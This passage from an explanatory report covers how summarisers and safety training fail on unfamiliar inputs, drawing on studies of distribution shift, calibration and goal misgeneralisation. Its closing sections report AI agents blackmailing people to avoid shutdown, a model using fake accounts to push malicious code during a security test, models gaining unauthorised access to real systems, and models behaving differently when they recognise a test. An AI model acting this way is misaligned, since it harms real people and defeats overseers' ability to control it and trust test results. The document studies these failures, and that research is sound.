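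Another possible remedy is to have the model do more work before it answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on 120 texts from all five collections. With the standard prompt, human summaries beat the models' 71% of the time on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness, where 50% would mean they were equal. These figures fell to 66% and 65% when the models first listed the main claims and the evidence for each, and to 69% and 64% when they instead checked and revised a draft. Most of the gap remained, and with both methods the models' summaries did worse against the human ones on conciseness than with the standard prompt. Liu and colleagues give only averages for these tests, so the extra work may have helped more with some kinds of text than with others.

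## Can failure on unfamiliar text be predicted or noticed?

A developer who has tested a summariser only on news would like to predict how it will do on conversation, or at least be warned when a summary is bad. Scores on familiar data often predict scores on unfamiliar data well, but only after someone has tested other models on the unfamiliar data. Warnings are less dependable, because a summariser's own confidence can become almost useless on unfamiliar text, and both people and software miss many errors in summaries of stories.

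### Accuracy on the line

The clearest evidence on prediction comes from programs that classify images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on images like its training images and on a shifted set, such as satellite photographs from later years, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

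The points often lay almost exactly on a line. The fit had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on a popular collection of small photographs and tested on a newer version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on the satellite photographs. An R² of 1 would put every point on the line. The models generally did worse on the shifted images, but their accuracy on familiar images predicted how much worse. Enlarging a model, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it.

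The line is straight only on a stretched scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

*Accuracy on the Line* gives a simplified explanation of the pattern, in which two classes of image are two clouds of points and a classifier is a boundary between them. A shift that moves the clouds closer together, or spreads each of them out, makes every boundary less accurate in a predictable way. If the distance between the clouds shrinks to 0.7 of its old value and their spread stays the same, then a is 0.7 and b is close to 0. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has a position of 1.28 there, so its position on the shifted data is 0.7 × 1.28, or about 0.90, which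 corresponds to an accuracy of 81.5%.

### Effective robustness

Some models do better on shifted data than the line predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to measure this:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is its accuracy on familiar data and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. Taori and colleagues illustrate the idea with two models, one falling from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. With the line from the example above, their effective robustness is as follows:

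| Model | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 72.2% | +2.8 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.5% | −5.5 points |

Model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so it is the better choice for someone who cares only about that data. Effective robustness shows whether a model handles the shift better than its accuracy on unshifted data would predict. A change to a model could raise its effective robustness while making it less accurate on both kinds of data, so Taori and colleagues also report the gain or loss in accuracy on the shifted data.

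In a test of 204 image models, most techniques intended to make models robust did nothing for shifts that arise naturally. Training on larger and more diverse collections sometimes helped. Even then, the more accurate models that stood out were only 1 to 2 points above the line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the standard test, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing the amount of training data without changing its mix does not affect effective robustness, which is how far a model sits above that line. If summarisers behave in the same way, more news articles might improve a summariser generally but would not improve its performance on conversation beyond what that general improvement predicts.

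### From Wikipedia to newspapers, Reddit and Amazon

Text models show a similar but looser pattern. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested over 100 models that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD, a public competition. Each SQuAD question is about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is a word or phrase in that paragraph. Scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

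The researchers wrote new tests using *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths and collected questions the same way for each test, so that the tests differed mainly in the kind of text. The table shows how many points each group lost compared with the original Wikipedia test. BERT was a leading language model at the time.

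| New text | All models, average | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The people tested were the study's own authors, who had practised on 500 questions and checked their answers, so they were better prepared than most readers. They and XLNet, the best model, both scored 95.1 on the original test. On Amazon reviews, they scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7, so equal scores on familiar text did not predict the gap of more than 10 points on unfamiliar text.

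The small human losses may have little to do with the kind of text. On a fresh set of Wikipedia questions, the same people scored 92.4, almost as low as on the Amazon reviews. The models, however, lost only about 1.5 points on average on those questions, so most of their loss on Reddit and Amazon comes from the kind of text.

The models' scores on Wikipedia predicted their scores on the new texts fairly well, with an R² of 0.97 for the *Times* and about 0.9 for Reddit and Amazon. Each extra point on Wikipedia went with 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so better models tended to lose less. But XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the *Times*, while BERT lost about 2. XLNet's exact-match score, which counts only answers identical to a correct one, fell by 40 points. A developer who relied on the trend would have expected XLNet, the best model, to handle newspaper articles easily.

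Miller and colleagues also looked for features of the texts that could explain the losses. About a fifth of the Amazon and Reddit questions they sampled used different words from the passage and required general knowledge to connect the two, compared with 8% of the original questions. But differences in the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the loss, and differences in grammar and answer type explained only a little. A developer therefore could not have predicted a 17-point fall by inspecting the Amazon reviews.

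The line alone can't give a warning either, because drawing it requires other models' scores on the new text. Someone first has to write and mark a test for each new kind of text. A developer can then estimate a new model's score on that test from its score on the old one, as long as the model resembles those used to draw the line.

Moving from Wikipedia to product reviews is also a milder shift than moving from news to conversation. All the passages in this study are written prose, and the answers are phrases copied from them. The results can't be used to predict how well a summariser will follow four people talking.

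### Where the line fails

In some cases there is no linear relationship from which to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* tested models on detecting tumours in images of breast tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (the same as guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Slides differ between hospitals largely because of how they are stained and photographed. The linear relationship was also weak when the researchers added simple random noise to photographs (R² = 0.44), but it was much stronger when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs (R² = 0.93).

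Models that score better on familiar data can even score worse on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the tissue images to compare versions of a model that differed only in the last stage of training. The versions that were more accurate on images from familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on images from the new one. They found the same reversal, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier researchers missed it because they compared too narrow a range of models, often only the final version of each.

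Their study describes five patterns that can appear when researchers plot many models:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild. |
| Vertical line (similar familiar accuracy, very different shifted accuracy) | Several features work on familiar data, but not all of them work on shifted data. |
| Flat line at low shifted accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing the models learned carries over. |
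| No clear pattern | Models rely on different features and also differ in familiar accuracy. |
| Falling line | A feature that helps on familiar data is misleading on shifted data. |

Teney and colleagues also saw the inverse pattern in another team's results for text. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored higher on familiar text tended to score lower on shifted text. For question answering, where the shift was milder, the other team found the usual pattern, in which the two scores rise together.

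Lead bias could produce a negative correlation between summarisation scores on news and on meetings, because relying more on the opening sentences might raise a system's news score while lowering its meeting score. The small set of Georgetown entity scores contains one such reversal, between news and fiction. CTRLSum, which often copied the first sentence, did slightly better than GPT-4 on news but much worse on fiction. A developer choosing between them by their news scores would have picked the worse system for stories.

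### When the training data covers most of the web

For BRIO, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is fairly clear, because all its summarisation examples came from the BBC. A general-purpose model was trained on some conversation, some fiction and some of almost everything else on the web. How far a kind of text is "out of distribution" for such a model is a matter of degree, and depends on how rare that text was in training and how much the model could learn about it from related kinds. Outsiders can seldom measure either for the leading models. A model trained on both news and conversation also has no obvious "familiar" test to compare its other scores with.

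*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 fine-tuned and prompted models on SQuAD, the reference test, and on 15 other question-answering datasets, including questions about film plots, CNN articles and school textbooks. Most models fine-tuned on SQuAD fell on one line relating their SQuAD scores to their scores on the other datasets. Models that were only prompted, with or without a few examples, were well above that line. Among GPT-style models, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples instead of 16 lowered effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on the other datasets exceeds what the line predicts from its SQuAD score.

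The best fine-tuned model scored about the same as the best prompted model on the 15 other datasets and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so the scores don't show that prompted models handle unfamiliar questions better. The prompted model's score dropped less outside SQuAD partly because it had no special advantage on SQuAD to lose. The datasets also differ in how people wrote the questions and answers, so some of the fine-tuned models' losses may come from having learned SQuAD's conventions, much as BRIO learned the BBC's. Still, the best prompted model matched the best fine-tuned one on those 15 datasets without any fine-tuning, which is good evidence that broad pretraining transfers widely. Among models fine-tuned in the usual way, neither design nor size had much effect on robustness in this study.

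Large models can generalise to texts they have never seen. GPT-4 covered the plots of unpublished stories well, and the leading models of early 2026 fell no further behind human writers on novels than on news. But short stories and novels are common kinds of text, so these results don't show how models handle a kind that is nearly absent from their training data.

A gradual change in familiarity need not produce a gradual fall in performance. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of research on distribution shift, warns that the performance of large language models can fall abruptly when the shift is severe, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Small changes can matter too. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives a language model's accuracy before and after ten changes to its tasks.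 Four of them show how much the effect varies:

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | Different language | 98% | 83% |
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | Rephrased sentence | 98% | 71% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | New symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Added distractor | 65% | 55% |

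On the first task, rephrasing the sentence lowered accuracy more than changing the language did. How different two inputs seem to a person is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model's accuracy will fall.

### Confidence and abstention

If nobody can predict a failure, the system might at least detect it. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right:

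P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Suppose a system answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and another 40 with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, it gets 54 of the first group and 24 of the second right, or 78% overall. A user who wants more reliable answers can have it abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%. It then answers only the first 60 questions, but gets 90% of them right.

A shift to unfamiliar text can damage a system's calibration and still leave abstention useful. Suppose a system states the same confidence on 100 unfamiliar questions as it did on familiar ones, but gets only 42 of the 60 it is more confident about and 12 of the other 40 right. Its confidence is far too high, but abstaining on the 40 raises its accuracy from 54% to 70%. If it instead gets 33 of the 60 and 21 of the 40 right, its overall accuracy is still 54%, but abstaining raises it only to 55%,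 because its confidence now barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

The quality of a summary is a matter of degree, so researchers can compare a model's confidence with people's ratings. Ren, Luo and colleagues did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), using PEGASUS, the model from which BRIO was developed, fine-tuned on the BBC articles in XSum. They measured confidence by the perplexity of each summary, which is low when the model gives its own words a high probability. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5.

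Confidence was a weak guide to summary quality even on BBC articles, which were familiar text, and almost no guide on messenger chats. The rank correlation between confidence and quality was 0.256 for the articles and 0.068 for the chats. Ignoring ties, this means that when two summaries of BBC articles differed in quality, the model was more confident in the better one about 63% of the time. For chats, the figure was about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

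The model was also often more confident on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, so a model can give it a high probability even when it doesn't fit the article.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren and colleagues had more success with a measure that doesn't rely on the model's confidence. As a model writes a summary, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists to get one list, w, for the whole summary. They then measured how far w was from the average for the training summaries, μ, allowing for how much those summaries vary, Σ:

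distance = (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

Finally, they measured the same kind of distance from the model's summaries of general web pages and subtracted it. A negative result means that a summary is closer to the BBC training summaries than to the web-page summaries.

The table shows how well each measure distinguishes other kinds of text from BBC articles. Each figure is the chance that the measure rates a random text of that kind as less familiar than a random BBC article, so guessing would give 0.5.

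| Texts | Perplexity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Personal stories on Reddit | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Messenger chats | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Distance is excellent for detecting a change in the kind of text, but it predicts people's ratings of summaries poorly within one kind. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.385 across all four rated collections but only 0.053 on BBC articles alone. Combining distance with perplexity raised the correlations to 0.415 across the four collections and 0.250 on BBC articles.

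When the researchers used the combined measure to discard the least promising summaries, the Reddit stories and chats went first. The system discarded almost no news summaries until it had removed 30% of the total. This method would stop a news summariser from producing bad summaries of chats, but largely by withholding chat summaries, so anyone who needed them would have to use another system or a human writer.

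A model may also handle unfamiliar text well. In a parallel experiment on translation, the measure failed to flag legal documents as unfamiliar, probably because they shared so much vocabulary with the training data, but the model still translated them well.

It is less clear how to apply the method to a general-purpose model. Ren and colleagues expected it to work with models like GPT-3, but did not test any. Their method compares BBC summaries with general web text, but for a model trained on most of the web, the general text is the training data. A conversation might then look familiar even if the model summarises it badly.

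More recent work looks inside the model for signs that a particular answer is wrong. In the ten tests in *Internal Causal Mechanisms*, the model's output probabilities scored from 0.49 to 0.93 as predictors of whether its answers were correct. Methods based on the internal values that cause the model's answer were much more reliable, and one of them scored highest in eight of the ten tests. However, these tasks have a single right answer, while a summary contains many claims and can also fail by leaving something out.

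### Errors that readers miss

A bad summary of an unfamiliar text can be as fluent as a good one, so detecting errors requires comparing it with the source. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and software detect such errors in summaries of fiction. They had three language models each summarise 32 short stories from Reddit, most less than a page long, making 96 summaries.

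The results depended heavily on who checked the summaries. In a first trial, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Workers from Upwork, a site for freelancers, judged 64% faithful, and the researchers judged 45% faithful. Ren and colleagues' quality ratings also came from Mechanical Turk, so careless rating may explain some of the weak correlations they found.

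The researchers then compared three ways of checking whether summaries were faithful. First, three Upwork workers marked every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The workers agreed almost perfectly, which researchers usually take as a sign that labels are correct. Second, three of the study's authors checked each summary and discussed their disagreements. Third, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three other workers decided whether the suggestions were right.

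Each method found real errors that the other two had missed. After the researchers combined the results and removed false alarms, they counted 36 of the 96 summaries (37.5%) as faithful, down from the 63.5% reported by the first group. The counts in this table were calculated from the study's percentages.

| Checker | Faulty summaries detected (of 60) | Sound summaries rejected (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
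| Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| The researchers | 43 | 0 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |
| GPT-4, checking one claim at a time | 35 | 10 |
| GPT-4, judging the whole summary | 21 | 7 |
| Claude 3, judging the whole summary | 5 | 0 |

The first two groups have zeros partly because the final labels accepted every error that either group reported. The Upwork workers still missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries, despite agreeing so closely. When GPT-4 checked claims separately, it detected as many faulty summaries as the workers did, but it also rejected 10 sound ones. No automatic method reached 70% balanced accuracy on the whole collection, where guessing would give 50%.

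The missed errors were often small, such as a wrong pronoun, but some reversed the meaning of a story. In one story, the narrator prays that a woman will be his valentine, she accepts, and he says "Her heart was mine." He then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat. A summary described him as dreaming of finding love, and the Upwork workers missed the error. It is obvious once someone points it out, but the summary matches the literal meaning of the story's opening.

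Newer models may make errors that are harder to find. The Upwork workers detected 15 faulty summaries by the older models and 20 by the newer ones, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3. At least one of the three workers had missed the error in 6 of the 15 older-model summaries and 15 of the 20 newer-model summaries. The two groups of models summarised different stories, so this comparison is only suggestive.

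Checking software can suffer from distribution shift too. Two of the programs, AlignScore and UniEval, give a score, and the user chooses the threshold below which it counts as a warning. Subbiah and colleagues chose these thresholds using summaries by the older models. AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 63% on those summaries but 55% on summaries by the newer models, and UniEval's fell from 69% to 54%. These falls may partly come from fitting the thresholds to only 33 summaries. But a developer who tunes a checker on last year's summarisers would also risk lower accuracy on newer ones.

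The study didn't include news, so it can't show that checkers do worse on fiction. Other studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to short stories. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the main topics of interviews and meetings in TofuEval, and Claude gave top marks to far more story summaries than the stories' writers did. The models tested as checkers are more than two years old, and current ones may well be better. But a developer should measure how many errors a checker finds on the kind of text it will be used on, using summaries from the developer's current summariser. If a checker finds only 35 of every 60 faulty summaries, a summariser that fails 60% of the time will appear to fail about 35% of the time.

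### Do repeated summaries agree?

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different summary each time. Large disagreement between summaries could be a useful warning that requires no reference summary. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small open models each write 100 summaries of 96 documents, without changing the prompt or settings. The documents were news articles, medical papers and judgments of India's Supreme Court.

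Each summary received an AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports the summary. The table shows the standard deviation of these scores divided by their average, so a higher figure means less consistent scores.

| Kind of text | Gemma 3 (4B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Medical papers | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Court judgments | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

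The scores varied most on news, probably the most familiar of the three kinds of text. Some of that variation reflects differences between documents, but scores for summaries of the same document also varied most on news. Length may be part of the reason. The human-written summaries averaged 58 words for news, 204 for medical papers and 880 for judgments. If the models' summaries differed in length in the same way, one unsupported sentence would affect the score of a news summary much more than that of a longer summary.

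The study also reports a worst-case measure of stability for each document:

stability = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

For one CNN article, Gemma's stability was 0.006, so its best and worst summaries scored at almost opposite ends of AlignScore's 0-to-1 scale. Stability depends on only two of the 100 summaries, and a low value could reflect either a change in the facts or erratic scoring. Bhatnagar and colleagues say AlignScore's behaviour needs investigation. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, was much steadier in all three genres.

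None of the documents were conversations or stories, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the study doesn't show how much a current model's summaries of a phone call would vary. It does show that judging a small model by one summary per document can be unreliable. A user could likewise ask for several summaries of a call and check any point on which they differ, such as the day of an appointment.

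Agreement between summaries is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because they can share a mistake. In one *STORYSUMM* story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother who had been cruel, and hears her voice shouting insults. Three models from two companies summarised the story, and all described the conversation as fond or comforting.

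## Does safety training also weaken outside the situations it covered?

Safety training is meant to prevent a model from doing harm, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a crime. Like training in summarisation, it covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used. Much of it uses short chats, and several studies suggest that it transfers poorly to agents, which are models that perform multi-step tasks on a computer. However, the method in *SIGMA* (2026) improved agents' behaviour by training on chats alone, so the gap is not inevitable.

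A system can fail on unfamiliar input by losing a skill, as BRIO did when it failed to follow the plot of the Frankfurt story, or by keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. In training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them in the right order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully round the obstacles but kept following the partner, although it could observe that it was losing points.

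An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that followed the wrong partner scored far below zero. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. They define it only by behaviour, so a system can have an "aim" in this sense without wanting a goal or representing one internally.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In training, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, which varied enough that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few.

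The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going to the coin and going right had earned the same points, so the rewards didn't favor either aim, and going right was probably easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path τ satisfies, on average:

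p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is following a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many possible rules. In tests on example paths through a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed system, while a path that got stuck after the starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for complex games, where researchers have to infer the goal from further experiments.

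In one such experiment, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right rather than for the wall. But positions beside the wall got the highest rating from the part of the agent that estimates how promising each situation is. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

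Similar failures occurred in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Agent's behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem about 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected more keys than it could use |

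An agent can fail in this way and still have a moderate success rate. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent made no attempt to seek out the coin, yet got it in 59% of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent could not have learned which aim was right from more levels with the coin at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a little variety was not enough in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

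### Wrong aims in language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a computer works out an expression such as "j + o − 6" by first asking the user for the value of each letter. Every example had two unknown letters, and Gopher also did well with one or three. But when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

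News-trained summarisers show both failures. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to do the task well. By that standard, BRIO's improvement after a little fine-tuning suggests that part of its trouble with conversation was a wrong aim, since it had been competently writing BBC introductions. CTRLSum's tendency to copy the first sentence is an even clearer case of a wrong aim. Losing track of who "him" refers to, by contrast, is a lack of skill.

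### From chat to agents

In the usual forms of safety training, a model produces two answers to one short text, and the training makes answers like the better one more likely. An agent is a language model inside other software, called a scaffold, which gives the model information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's good behaviour when answering short texts may not carry over to its behaviour as an agent, because the two settings differ in inputs, possible actions, length of interaction and internal processing.

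In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it would. An agent in the same situation might see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. The agent isn't told that the update will replace it or that it could copy itself. The questionnaire states the main point outright, as a news report does, while the agent has to infer it from scattered remarks, as it would in a conversation.

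Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which language models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even when no one used a trick to get past their safeguards. Lynch and colleagues found that agents from all the leading developers would resort to harmful acts such as blackmail to avoid shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how much worse agents behave than chatbots.

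The most direct evidence comes from a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, because it examined the effect of the training itself. They applied standard training based on human feedback to a model that already behaved badly. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

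Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the gap is in general. Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of skill. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, and a model that would refuse the whole plan may fail to recognise it one step at a time.

Training agents directly is an obvious remedy. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including one that teaches an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. But most of this work covers agents that use clearly labelled tools. An agent that works by clicking on a screen has fewer clues about what each action does. Customers can also put a model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, so training with one scaffold may not be enough.

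### Does safety carry over less well than skill?

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares programs trained to imitate a teacher that carried out tasks safely with programs trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both behaviours were about equally easy to learn on the training tasks, but on new tasks the programs were considerably worse at imitating the safe teacher than the other one.

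The paper's explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, deleting files safely may mean checking for a backup, while paying an invoice safely may mean checking the account number. Learning both rules doesn't teach a system what to check before sending an email. If this explanation is right, more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough to make a system safe on other tasks.

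*SIGMA* reports more encouraging results. It uses a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave, to train a model on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas. This training made the model safer in agent tests that lasted many turns. The model still refused few harmless requests, and its general abilities remained stable.

The gains depended on whether the training scored answers against the model spec, a rubric, or both. Training on the spec score alone raised the model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, to 26.7, which was worse than before training. Training on the rubric score alone lowered it to 16.1 but did not help on a second test, Agentic Misalignment. Broad improvement required both scores. A balanced spec that explained its rules worked best, perhaps because reasons can apply to situations that no example covers. These results show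 that chat training can make agents safer, though not that it makes them as safe as the same model in chat.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that refusal training suits chatbots because the harm is in the text they write, whereas an agent does harm by exceeding the authority its user gave it. For example, the command to delete a set of backups is the same whether or not the user has the right to delete them. The text the model sees doesn't show whether the user has that right, so no amount of training could teach the model to tell. The paper concludes that software outside the model should enforce limits on what an agent can do.

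That is a good reason to restrict agents' permissions, but it doesn't show that training is useless, and the gains in *SIGMA* are evidence against that. An agent can also learn to ask when it is unsure of its authority, as in the method that requires confirmation for sensitive actions.

### Security tests that affected real people

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push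 Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The model kept its skills in this incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles the CoinRun agent's fault, in that the model pursued part of what its users wanted and ignored the rest. But we can't tell from the incident how far safety training weakens in new situations, because there was no comparable test in a familiar one.

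### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers can't test every situation, so they have to argue from the ones they have tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, which broadly means processing inside a model that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The report distinguishes two kinds. Pervasive misalignment would occur across a wide range of inputs, so it should show up in testing, while context-dependent misalignment occurs in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe pervasive misalignment exists without its knowledge. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

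The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim about context-dependent misalignment is probably true but finds the arguments for it weak, because they rest mostly on Anthropic's past experience. A model might, for example, be misaligned when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and good results in tests it recognizes would then offer little reassurance.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident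 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning depends little on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations, because even a model with the wrong aims can't cause a catastrophe if it lacks the ability. Although greater ability makes a summariser more reliable on unfamiliar text, it also makes a model with the wrong aims more dangerous. This reassurance will therefore weaken as models improve, unless the evidence about their aims improves too.

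Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

### How far the comparison with genre goes

Narrow training hurts both news-trained summarisers and chat-trained agents, and more varied examples can help both. A discourse parser improved slightly when trained on more varied genres, and the CoinRun agent improved when a few training levels had the coin in a different place. But a developer who has trained a summariser only on news can easily name what is missing, such as conversation and fiction. It is harder to spot everything that happens to stay the same throughout safety training, as the coin's position did in CoinRun.

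Aims are also harder to score than summaries. Readers can check a summary against its source, even if they miss some errors, but different aims can produce the same good behaviour. During training, the CoinRun agent would have scored equally high with either aim. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on published alignment tests. Without a trusted score for aims in unfamiliar situations, researchers can't calculate anything like effective robustness for them, and a model's stated confidence that it would behave well can't replace that score.

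The largest difference is that an agent may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, while a summariser has no obvious reason to treat a test conversation differently from a similar real one. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the AISI scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement.

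Such awareness can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. At least some of the harm may therefore have come from a false belief rather than a wrong aim.

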